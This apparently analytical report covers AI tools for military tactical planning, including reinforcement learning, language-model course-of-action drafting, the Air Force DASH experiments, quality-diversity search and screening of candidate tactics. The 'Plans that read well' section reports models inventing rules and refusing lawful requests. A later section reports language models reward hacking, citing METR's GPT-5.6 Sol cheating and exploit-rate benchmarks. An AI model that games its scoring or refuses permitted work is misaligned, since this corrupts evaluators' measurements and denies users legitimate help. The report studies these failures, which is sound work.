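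Two parts of the aim conflict. If the engine revises a tactic during an operation, crews have no time to try it in a cockpit simulator, and the commander can check only the explanation on the screen. The enemy could also exploit the use of live data, because a fleet of cheap decoys would change the sensor data and perhaps the engine's recommendations.

### AGAMOTTO and the squad that never attacked

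*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a smaller-scale prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute for leaders who may have only a few hours to plan. The prototype connects the Tactical Assault Kit, a widely used military map and planning tool, to a simulator called RIDE. The test scenario put a squad of about ten soldiers against an enemy squad of similar size, with no vehicles, aircraft or artillery, in a mock village at the National Training Center in California.

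AGAMOTTO evaluates a plan by simulating it. The leader draws a route on the map, and the software passes the positions and route in a standard message format to RIDE, where a simulated squad follows the route and fights. This worked for a single squad, and Corbett expects it to help leaders estimate movement times, firing ranges and casualties. But the simulated soldiers could not enter buildings or take cover in them, a serious omission for a fight in a village.

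The software generated a plan using soft actor-critic, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards exploration. The agent received only its own coordinates and those of its objective. Corbett set a six-hour limit on a commercial computer costing about $4,000 to $5,000. Early attempts took more than eight hours and usually ran out of steps before the agent settled on a policy. A later baseline run, with the simulation at 50 times normal speed, took 3.8 hours and simulated about eight days of ground combat. Corbett then changed one setting at a time.

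| Version | Minutes of training | Average reward | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 229 | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 155 | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 209 | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 212 | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual kills or losses | 211 | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

All five runs met the time limit, and none produced a successful attack. The three versions with the highest rewards killed nobody. Corbett thinks the agents settled too early on a mediocre solution and concludes that this kind of reinforcement learning, used alone, is unlikely to suit tactical planning.

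The scoring rules suggest another reason. The squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy unit and 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed, or about 9.5 points in all. It also earned 0.002 points for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy. If it made a decision at each of an episode's 5,000 steps, it could earn up to 10 points by moving closer without attacking. It lost only 0.0008 points for moving away, so even stepping back and forth raised its score. The baseline squad killed nobody, so its 7.75 points must have come from moving closer, and more computing time would not have corrected that incentive.

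Corbett proposes starting from the leader's plan, which is probably better than random movement even if it isn't the best available. One method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a second network to distinguish the leader's actions from the agent's, and rewards the agent when this network classifies its actions as the leader's. The reward doesn't depend on the mission score, so the agent learns to copy the leader and isn't rewarded for doing better.

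The other method, advantage-weighted actor-critic, keeps the mission score and gives each recorded action a weight of

exp(A/λ)

where A is the action's advantage and λ sets how strongly the advantage counts. With λ at 1, an action with an advantage of +1 gets about seven times the weight of one with an advantage of −1. The agent therefore copies the better parts of the leader's plan and can still improve on the rest.

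Corbett has tested neither method. Both would probably save time by keeping the search near an existing plan. That is reasonable for a squad leader with three hours to prepare, but it makes the software less likely to find an attack the leader would not have considered.

### How a language model drafts a course of action

A language model can plan for a new map without first training on fights there. It has learned from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and it writes a plan as a likely continuation of the mission description. The options come from its training text and the prompt.

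*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) was an early test of this method at the US Army Research Laboratory. The prompt gave GPT-4 Turbo the mission, the position of every unit, the coordinates of four bridges and a few lines of doctrine. It allowed two commands, one to move a unit to a point, fighting anything on the way, and one to attack a particular enemy unit. The model returned a plan with a name, a short rationale and one command for each of 16 friendly units. Software ran the plan in *StarCraft II* against 17 enemy units, which held scripted positions or followed a fixed patrol.

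The plans took seconds to write, while the best earlier learning method needed 112,000 simulated battles. Even without human comments, the text-only version had a higher average score than that method. After two rounds of comments, the best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average.

The comments contributed some of the result. The second was an instruction to send only the scout to one bridge and to split most of the other units into two groups, each heading for an enemy artillery unit, which is already most of a plan. The sample was also effectively smaller than 50 runs. Goecks and Waytowich ran each of five plans ten times, but the game is mostly deterministic, so the average depends more on the five plans than on the repeated runs.

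COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, perhaps because each unit kept its first command for the whole battle. The same format rules out the decoy manoeuvre, because neither command lets the left aircraft approach and then turn away without fighting.

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a harder problem, in which bombers and fighters attack a target behind layered air defences. It divides the work among several agents. One proposes routes, another estimates each route's likely success, losses and time, and a third writes timed orders for every aircraft. A rule-based check then sends impossible orders back for repair. The finished plans run unchanged in a two-dimensional simulator against an opponent that predicts where the aircraft will go.

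The combined system succeeded in 61 per cent of runs, averaged over an easy and a difficult setting. Success rates for single models given the whole task ranged from 3 per cent (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) to 49 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The difference is good evidence that dividing the work helped in this simulator, although the same team built the planner and the opponent.

Changing the simulated opponent made an even larger difference to the success rate. In the easy setting, Qwen's plans succeeded in 4 per cent of runs against the predicting opponent and in 67 per cent against one controlled by another language model, GLM-5. All the figures for the GLM-5 opponent are multiples of a third, which suggests as few as three runs, so the 67 per cent is very uncertain.

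### Plans that read well and leave things out

A simulator can reveal that an aircraft can't carry out an order, but not that the plan addresses the wrong problem. Military staffs try to prevent that mistake with mission analysis, in which they set out the tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a course of action. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on this step. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the models' briefs. Another language model graded the briefs, and its verdicts agreed with those of four trained planners about as well as the planners agreed with one another.

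The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Briefs from the main group of 16 models contained 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, and 33 per cent of those that the model had to infer. About 60 per cent of the failures were plain omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". A reader would not notice the omission until someone needed the names to arrange overflight permission.

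The models were worst at identifying the information the commander would need and the decisions the situation would force. In the example team, one such decision is what to do when the data link fails, and a fluent plan could easily leave it out.

A separate group of test items checked for specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and each brief contained about four. The 3,000-word limit caused part of the shortfall, since scores rose without it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs by human staff for comparison, so it is unclear whether 62 per cent is better or worse than a human planning team would score.

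Language models also make legal errors. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and scored their decisions against a rubric instead of simulating them. Models small enough to run on field equipment broke the law of war at rates approaching 70 per cent. The leading commercial models mostly complied, and asking models to write out their reasoning reduced violations. Decisions got worse in complex terrain, when one side greatly outnumbered the other, and when information was missing.

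Models can also be too restrictive. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) reports that some models invented rules or constraints to justify an answer, while others refused lawful requests. In *MA-Bench*, a content filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for one crisis and four out of five for another. An invented rule may be harder to catch than a refusal, because it removes an option without the commander knowing that the option existed.

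### Known doctrine in a new arrangement

COA-GPT's prompt named six forms of manoeuvre, including envelopment, infiltration and the flank attack. If the model's plan sends tanks over the northern bridge to attack from the side, the course of action is new for that map, but the tactic was already in the prompt. Such a plan can still help a staff that is short of time and might otherwise have considered only two of the six forms.

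The published tests cannot show whether a language model has devised a new tactic. Goecks and Waytowich measured score and casualties, and Huang and colleagues measured success and cost, so a textbook attack and an original one with the same result would look alike. *MA-Bench* awards points only for findings that its experts wrote down beforehand, so an insight none of them had would earn nothing. Li and colleagues checked for simple recall by giving models the openings of scenarios and discarding any scenario that a model could continue from the historical record. This makes it less likely that a model was repeating what a real commander did, but it does not show that the model's answer was new.

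The SCEPTER methods also recombine what people have supplied, but they choose among the combinations by simulated results. A language model working alone chooses by what usually comes next in text, which favours familiar plans. But it can draw on much more than one expert's flowchart, including material on naval deception, hunting and chess. An engineer could use it to suggest additions to the list of moves, then run a tree search to find which of them win. Huang and colleagues do part of this, but their loop repairs plans that break rules, and they use the simulated fights mainly to rank the finished plans.

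## How much the search widens the range of options

People who build or buy planning software often claim that it widens the range of options. This claim can mean four different things, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| More options | A count of usable options from people and from software, for the same problem in the same time |
| More different options | A grouping of the options by what the forces do, and a measure of how the options spread over the groups |
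| Options no expert had considered | A list of the experts' own ideas, written before they saw the software's |
| Better options | A fair test, with judges who do not know where each option came from |

The chance of finding an outstanding option depends on how many separate ideas the search produces. Suppose each separate idea has a 1 per cent chance of being outstanding. Ten ideas then give about a 10 per cent chance of at least one outstanding option, and 300 ideas give about 95 per cent. But if 290 of the 300 options are versions of one idea, the list contains only 11 separate ideas and the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

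### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas in 2025. They brought software developers together with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* covers the second, and DVIDS, the US military's media service, published the official account of the third.

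| | DASH 1, April | DASH 2, July | DASH 3, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Four companies and an Air Force team | Six companies and an Air Force team | Six companies and an Air Force team |
| Users | US and Canadian battle managers | US Air Force battle managers | US, Canadian and British operators |
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Match weapons to targets | Write courses of action with several steps |
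| Speed | Decisions seven times faster | Recommendations 16 times faster | Up to 90% faster |
| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | About 30 times as many solutions | More, with no figure |
| Quality | Errors on a par with people's | Errors on a par with people's | 97% valid for the best machine, 48% for people |

In DASH 1, the crews worked through a scenario without the new tools before facing similar scenarios with them, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people did alone, so three times as many valid solutions works out to only about one and a half times as many per problem.

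The most quoted number comes from DASH 2, where two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) omits "each", which makes the total look half as large. Each system averaged about 300 solutions per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to read one system's output, so the software also ranked its recommendations.

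This is good evidence that the search produces more options, but each option was a choice of weapon for a target, which is much narrower than a tactic. Ten aircraft, six weapons and five supporting aircraft give 300 combinations, and many would differ only in which of two similar jets drops the same bomb. The public accounts don't report how much the 6,000 solutions differed from one another.

The published figures for DASH 2 are also hard to reconcile. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, gave a separate comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). People wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds. By that comparison, the software was 120 times faster for the whole set and 400 times faster per option, and it produced about three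 times as many options. The official figures are 16 times faster and 30 times as many options. The officials were probably describing different measurements, but the accounts do not explain which.

Claude added that some of the machine's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software recommending a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. An expert would catch that mistake in one plan but could easily miss it among 300. DefenseScoop reports that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, about 90 options in a list of 300 would be invalid.

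### Who graded the plans in DASH 3

DASH 3 gave people and software harder problems, such as moving aircraft after an attack on their base or protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to DVIDS, the best machine's plans reached 97 per cent "viability and tactical validity", compared with 48 per cent for people's plans. People took about 19 minutes to produce each plan.

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither account identifies the graders or gives their criteria for a viable plan or the number of plans. Neither reports whether the graders knew which plans came from software. The criteria matter because an evaluator who checks only whether every aircraft has enough fuel will get a different percentage of viable plans from one who judges whether each plan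 would succeed.

If both percentages are simple shares of plans, rounded to a whole number, the best machine must have produced at least 29 plans and the people at least 21. Even with samples that small, a 49-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The more serious doubts concern what the Air Force compared.

The comparison set the best of several machines against typical human performance. Suppose seven tools were equally good, each with a 90 per cent chance of producing a valid plan. With 29 plans from each, the luckiest tool would score about 97 per cent on average. Picking the winner afterwards can therefore add several points, though it can't explain most of the gap. A fairer comparison would set the average tool against the average crew, or the best tool against the best crew, and then test the winners again on new problems.

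The conditions also made the task hard for the people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most had experience of air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people had to remember it.

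The developers of the best machine had prepared that briefing for their software by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. The machine's score therefore partly reflects their work before the test. A staff that received a new briefing during a real operation might not have time for this preparation.

According to DVIDS, the simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. This gap may have made the task easier for the software. A plan that sent an infrared weapon into cloud, the kind of mistake Claude had described after DASH 2, might not have counted as invalid.

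The DASH 3 result is still encouraging because it suggests that a well-prepared tool can help people who face an unfamiliar problem and have little time. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later event at which software measured each trial in real time, but gives no new figures for validity.

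### How to count different options

To measure whether a list is diverse, analysts can sort its options into groups by what the forces do, then work out the share p of the options in each group. A common measure of how evenly the options are spread is the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

The exponential of this number, exp(H), is the effective number of groups. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) uses it to study the board game Go. Players in the paper's database had opened with 256 different pairs of first moves, if mirror images count as the same. But eight of these pairs accounted for 90 per cent of the games, and the effective number was 11.1. This means the players' choices were about as varied as if they had used 11 pairs equally often.

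For an invented case with tactics, suppose a search returns 300 options for the example team. In 290 of them, the left aircraft acts as a decoy, with small differences in timing. Each of the other ten does something unlike anything else on the list. Then

H = −(290/300) ln(290/300) − 10 × (1/300) ln(1/300) ≈ 0.033 + 0.190 = 0.223

and exp(H) is about 1.25. A staff that writes only 12 options, two in each of six groups, has an effective number of 6. By this measure the short list is almost five times as diverse, although it is 25 times shorter.

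The low number reflects what a commander would find by reading options at random, which is mostly decoys. The ten unusual options add little to it, yet by a simple count the long list has 11 groups to the other list's 6. If software can pick out one example from each group, the long list may be more useful. Analysts should therefore report both measures.

Both also depend on how analysts group the tactics. If they decide that the timing of the turn matters and divide the 290 decoys into 29 groups of ten, the effective number rises from 1.25 to about 32, even though the tactics are the same. Analysts who choose the groups after seeing the results can make a search look as diverse as they like. They should set the grouping rule beforehand and show pilots some pairs of options to check that the pilots draw the same distinctions.

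A longer list also tends to contain more groups simply because it is longer. The database Beheim used holds far more recent games than old ones, so he repeatedly drew 100 games at random from each period and averaged the results. An evaluator could likewise compare ten human options with many random samples of ten from the machine's 300.

### Keeping the best tactic of each kind

An ordinary search often produces lists like the one with 290 decoys, because copies of a successful tactic crowd out everything else. Quality-diversity search is meant to prevent this by looking for good tactics that differ in what they do. Its best-known method is MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). According to *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020), researchers first used it to prepare many ways of walking for a six-legged robot, so that if the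 robot was damaged, it could quickly find one that still worked.

Engineers first choose a few behaviours to measure, which become the axes of a map. For the example team, they might choose the distance at which the left aircraft turns away from the enemy and the height that the right aircraft gains. They divide each axis into ranges to form a grid of cells. The algorithm then runs some random tactics in the simulator, measures these behaviours, and puts each tactic in the matching cell. After a while the map might look like this, with each cell showing the number of wins in 100 fights.

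| Left aircraft turns away at | Right aircraft climbs less than 1 km | Climbs 1 to 2 km | Climbs more than 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 km | 22 | 48 | 61 |
| 30 to 50 km | 35 | 57 | 40 |
| Less than 30 km, or never | 44 | Empty | 18 |

The algorithm picks a tactic from the map, changes it slightly and runs the new version. Suppose the left aircraft now turns at 45 kilometres, the right aircraft climbs 2.5 kilometres, and the team wins 52 fights. The new tactic replaces the one already in its cell, which won 40. If another version falls in the empty cell, the algorithm keeps it even if it wins only 25 fights. If a third wins 59 but falls in the cell whose tactic won 61, the algorithm discards it, although it beats everything else on the map. A search that kept only the highest scores would keep the version with 59 wins and discard the one with 25. The cycle repeats until the computing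 budget runs out.

The weak tactic with 25 wins may be worth keeping because a small change could turn it into a good tactic that the search would not have reached from the decoys. But a full map can still include tactics that aren't useful. *AutoQD* (2025) gives the example of a simulated walker that hops on one leg, which is different from normal walking but slower. Engineers can set a minimum score and count only the cells that meet it. In the map above, only two of the eight tactics win more than half their fights.

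They also shouldn't use the map's own cells to prove its diversity. Each cell holds one tactic, so eight filled cells always have an effective number of 8, however similar the tactics are. A fair measure has to sort the tactics into groups that someone else has chosen.

### MAP-Elites in simulated fights

The published uses closest to combat are mostly games. *Generating Diverse and Competitive Play-Styles for Strategy Games* (2021) used the method to produce agents with different styles of play. *DEI* (2026) applied it to a contest in which small programs fight inside a computer's memory. One axis combined a program's length with how long it survived, and the other measured how much of the memory it touched. It then tested the resulting programs against a separate set of human-written ones. Tactics need a similar test against opponents that took no part in the search.

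When the enemy changes, the number of wins in each cell of the map soon goes out of date. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) extends the method to contests in which both sides adapt. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) compared ways of choosing opponents in a game of pursuers and evaders. With random opponents, the pursuers covered 59 per cent of the possible behaviours and won 41 per cent of the time. When one form of ranking was used to choose opponents, they covered 50 per cent and won 47 per cent. Another gave almost the same win rate with 56 per cent coverage, so engineers may not have to give up much variety to get stronger tactics.

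In air combat, *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that earlier reinforcement-learning work did not consider population diversity. Planners have begun to ask for diversity; DISCORD, for example, aims for several distinct strategies. The Hanabi researchers used MAP-Elites to create varied teammates, and engineers could use it to create varied simulated pilots for training.

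### How the axes limit what counts as new

The people who choose a map's axes decide in advance which differences matter. *Illuminating the Space of Enemies Through MAP-Elites* (2022) describes a map that sorts video game enemies by how they move and which weapon they carry. The map has 42 cells, each with room for one enemy, such as one that carries a bow and flees. Combining a fleeing archer with a swordsman that follows the player can fill two more cells. But the number of cells is fixed, and an enemy with a new way of cooperating with others would have to share a cell with an ordinary one.

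The same would happen with the example team. Suppose the search finds a tactic in which the right aircraft switches off its radar, lets the enemy fly past and attacks from behind. The map records only when the left aircraft turns and how far the right one climbs. If this ambush wins 55 times and falls in the same cell as the decoy tactic with 61 wins, the algorithm discards it. A third axis for radar use would keep the ambush, but someone would first have to suspect that radar use mattered.

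Adding every plausible axis soon takes a lot of computing time. Six axes with ten ranges each give a million cells. Testing one tactic per cell in 100 fights takes 100 million fights, or about 28 hours at 1,000 fights a second, and a useful search has to try many tactics per cell.

*AutoQD* has the software find the axes itself, which reduces the influence of the designers' expectations. Across six test tasks, the method often produced the most diverse set of behaviours, though it tended to give up some quality. Software that looks for differences in recorded behaviour may still separate two tactics that a pilot considers identical, and it cannot find differences that the simulator does not record.

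### Options no expert had considered

The option in a filled cell is new to the search, but pilots may already know it. To find out, an evaluator could ask several experts to list their own options, working separately and without the software. People who do not know where each option came from would then sort the machine's and the experts' options into groups of similar ones. If the machine's options fall into 11 groups and the experts' options cover eight of those, the other three are possible discoveries. The evaluator should then ask the experts whether they had thought of those three and rejected them, because they may have left an idea off their lists for being a bad one.

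The published accounts of DASH do not describe such a test. The nearest evidence is a remark in DefenseScoop by Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who said he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs a sensor, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. The satellite option was useful and new to him, but a space operator would probably have suggested it at once. The X-31 manoeuvres are more likely to have been new, but nobody appears to have listed the pilots' own ideas first.

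Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a clearer case. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. Researchers could make such an estimate because they had many records of human games, but hardly any comparable records exist for pilots who lead uncrewed aircraft.

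### What Go players learned from the machines

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied what happened to human play afterwards. They examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, a program called KataGo, which plays better than any person, estimated the chance of winning after the human's choice and after its own. The quality score is

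100 − (KataGo's chance of winning − the human's chance of winning)

in percentage points. If the human's move gives a 47 per cent chance and KataGo's gives 50, the human scores 97.

A game counted as more novel the earlier it reached a sequence of moves that no previous game in the data contained. The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier.

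Novel moves improved more than familiar ones. Before the superhuman programs, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves scored 0.60 points higher than before and novel moves 1.11 points higher, which reduced the gap to 0.09 points.

The evidence suggests that the players did more than memorise the machine's moves. About 40 per cent of all human moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60 per cent. It rose after move 20 as well, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. When Shin and colleagues added 600,000 machine moves to the data, as if they had been played before 2016, the rise in human novelty hardly changed.

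These checks make it unlikely that copying explains everything, though some copying probably took place. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as such a program. KataGo's ratings are also an imperfect measure here, because players who had learned from similar programs would tend to score well on them.

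Shin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the programs caused the novelty or that the novelty caused the better play. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides stronger evidence that access to the programs mattered. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to them and did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

Beheim's results, from 118,348 human games played from 1600 to 2024, are more modest. The diversity of the first two moves rose moderately when the programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, then returned to its earlier pace of change. No new families of openings appeared. Programs that had learned without human games had also found many of the openings people already preferred.

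Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Shin and colleagues counted any new sequence, even one that differs from a known game by a single stone. Beheim measured how evenly players' choices were spread across broad types of opening. If every player adopts the same new move, novelty rises at first and diversity may then fall. The same could happen in an air force if all its squadrons used the same software and trained with the tactics it ranked highest.

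The improvement in Go may not carry over to combat, for several reasons. Go has exact rules and both players see the whole board, so a move that works in study works the same way in a match. KataGo can evaluate any position within seconds, and a professional can compare thousands of decisions with its recommended moves. A pilot who studies a simulated fight learns from a model of the radar, the missile and the enemy, and may learn the model's errors too. Real combat rarely provides the feedback to correct those errors, and the enemy does not publish records of its fights.

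Pilots might still benefit as the Go players did, by developing better ideas of their own after seeing the machine's. The Korean case suggests how to test this. An air force could give the software to some squadrons but not others for a year, then ask crews from both groups to plan new missions without it. Judges who did not know which crews had used the software could compare the plans for variety and quality. The judges would be slower and less reliable than KataGo, so the experiment would need many crews to detect an improvement as small as the one in Go.

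## Automatic screening of candidate tactics

A search may return 1,000 candidate tactics. A pilot who spent ten minutes reviewing each one would need about four weeks of full-time work, so software has to discard most of the candidates first. Engineers can use five filters for this.

| Filter | What it removes | What it can wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and doctrinal limits | Impossible manoeuvres and forbidden actions | Sound tactics that break with current habits |
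| Repeated runs in varied conditions | Lucky winners, and tactics that need one exact situation | Good tactics that had bad luck, and specialists |
| New opponents | Tactics that work only against the training opponents | Tactics that few real enemies could counter |
| A more detailed simulator | Tactics that depend on a simplification | Tactics that need something the new simulator lacks |
| Grouping of near-duplicates | Copies of one idea | A variant whose small difference matters |

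### Physical and doctrinal limits

The cheapest filter needs no new fights, because it reads the logs of those already run. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is flying at a height of 8,000 metres and a speed of 250 metres a second. Ten seconds later it is at 9,000 metres and 300 metres a second. An aircraft can trade height for speed, so engineers combine the two into an energy height:

E = h + v²/2g

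Here h is the height, v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft's energy height has risen from about 11,200 to 13,600 metres, at 240 metres a second. If the engine can add at most 100 metres a second, the flight is impossible and the win is probably a simulator artefact.

Evolutionary searches have produced many artefacts. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results. In one, from 1997, a researcher evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously fast. The software had braked so hard that the force value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave the landing a perfect score.

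A filter that compared the recorded force with a limit would have passed this solution, but an independent calculation would have caught it. Stopping a 20-tonne aircraft from 60 metres per second within 100 metres takes an average force of 360 kilonewtons, so a log that records no force for a stopped aircraft must be wrong.

In another case, the simulator saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer parts. The search found tiny robots that sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them back out hard enough to move them along. Engineers can look for such artefacts by halving the time step and rerunning the tactic, since a sound tactic's win rate should hardly change.

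Reinforcement learning finds artefacts too. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The agents earned nothing for using these objects and lost 10 points for straying too far outside an 18-metre square. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the researchers had to stop agents from running away forever. The hiders later learned to build forts, and the seekers learned to get around them by "surfing" on boxes, which worked because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. A filter that rejected everything surprising would also have removed the forts, which were the kind of behaviour the researchers had hoped for.

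These cases do not show how often a search produces artefacts, because researchers reported them for being striking. Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions.

Doctrinal limits rule out actions that are possible but commanders would not allow. Goecks and colleagues warn that learned policies will sacrifice forces if doing so raises the final score, which a commander may not accept. Software can reject any candidate tactic that would involve firing without the pilot's consent or losing more aircraft than the commander has agreed to risk.

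But limits based on current practice can remove good tactics. A rule against flying beyond the stall would have rejected the X-31's most interesting manoeuvres. The 500-foot training rule would have rejected the winning agent's closest head-on passes in the AlphaDogfight Trials. A screen can reasonably reject a tactic that breaks the laws of physics or the law of war, but a warning label is enough for one that only breaks a training rule or a habit.

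Goecks and colleagues point out that rejected candidates can also help engineers repair the simulator. After a repair, the search has to run again and may find another error. In one case that Lehman and colleagues collected, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put every atom at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the next solution broke a different physical law.

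### Recent systems that exploit their scoring

More capable software has not solved this problem. The recent evidence comes mainly from language models that write and run programs, where researchers call the problem reward hacking. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. METR was trying to estimate how long the tasks that the model completes half the time would take a person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

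Some capable models show little or none of this behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates ranging from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero was produced by training DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that V3 had a rate of only 0.6 per cent. This is a single pair of models, but the difference fits the concern that training a system for a score can also teach it to exploit the score.

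The methods in these studies would also suit tactics. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, counts an exploit only if the agent's commands show it, whether or not the agent explained its reasoning. Language models read every run, and people then check each finding. Under *EvalSafetyGap*, researchers should report whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole. For a tactic, engineers would correct the simulator error and run the tactic again. If its win rate falls from 90 to 50 per cent, it depended on the error. If the rate falls only to 85 per cent, the tactic may well be sound and worth keeping.

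An even simpler check compares the score with the mission result. It would have caught the simulated squads in Corbett's experiments that earned high rewards without killing any enemies.

### The luckiest of 1,000 candidates

The candidates that pass these checks may still owe their high scores to luck. Suppose 1,000 candidates each truly win half their fights, and each fights 100 times. The standard deviation of their measured win rates is

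√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or five percentage points. On average, the best of 1,000 such results is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the top candidate will appear to win about 66 per cent of its fights. In fact it is no better than the other 999.

Engineers can correct this by running the winner again and ignoring its original fights. In 100 new fights it will win about 50, and it has less than a 3 per cent chance of winning 60 or more. Pooling the old and new fights would give a win rate of about 58 per cent, which is still too high because the engineers chose this candidate for its lucky results in the old ones.

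A hundred new fights are too few to detect a small real advantage. The number needed to tell a true win rate of 55 per cent from 50 per cent is

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the advantage if it exists. With 100 fights, the chance of detecting it is less than one in five. If engineers are comparing two tactics and must measure both win rates, they need about 1,560 fights for each tactic.

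Running all 1,000 candidates 780 times would take 780,000 fights, but engineers can avoid most of them by testing in two stages. Suppose ten candidates truly win 60 per cent of their fights and the other 990 win 50 per cent. If the engineers keep every candidate that wins at least 59 of its first 100 fights, about 50 remain, of which 44 are ordinary and six are good. Another 780 fights each, or 39,000 in all, will separate these two groups with few mistakes. However, the first stage discards four of the ten good candidates.

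Luck also inflates the top candidate's win rate in the later stage. Even if all 50 remaining candidates were ordinary, the top scorer would win about 54 per cent of its 780 fights by chance. The engineers should therefore report its win rate from a further set of fights.

Simple simulators make large numbers of runs practical. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024) compared agents for combat simulations over 100,000 games each. A win rate measured over that many games would be accurate to about 0.3 percentage points. However, more runs reduce only the error due to chance and don't correct a simulator that makes a tactic look better than it is.

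### Varied conditions

Software can also vary the starting positions, the reliability of the missiles and the radar errors. Screening under these varied conditions removes tactics that work in only one exact situation, but it can also remove useful tactics that work well only in some conditions. Suppose a tactic wins 85 per cent of its fights in a quarter of the conditions and 41 per cent in the rest. Its average is only 52 per cent, but a pilot who can recognise the right conditions would want it.

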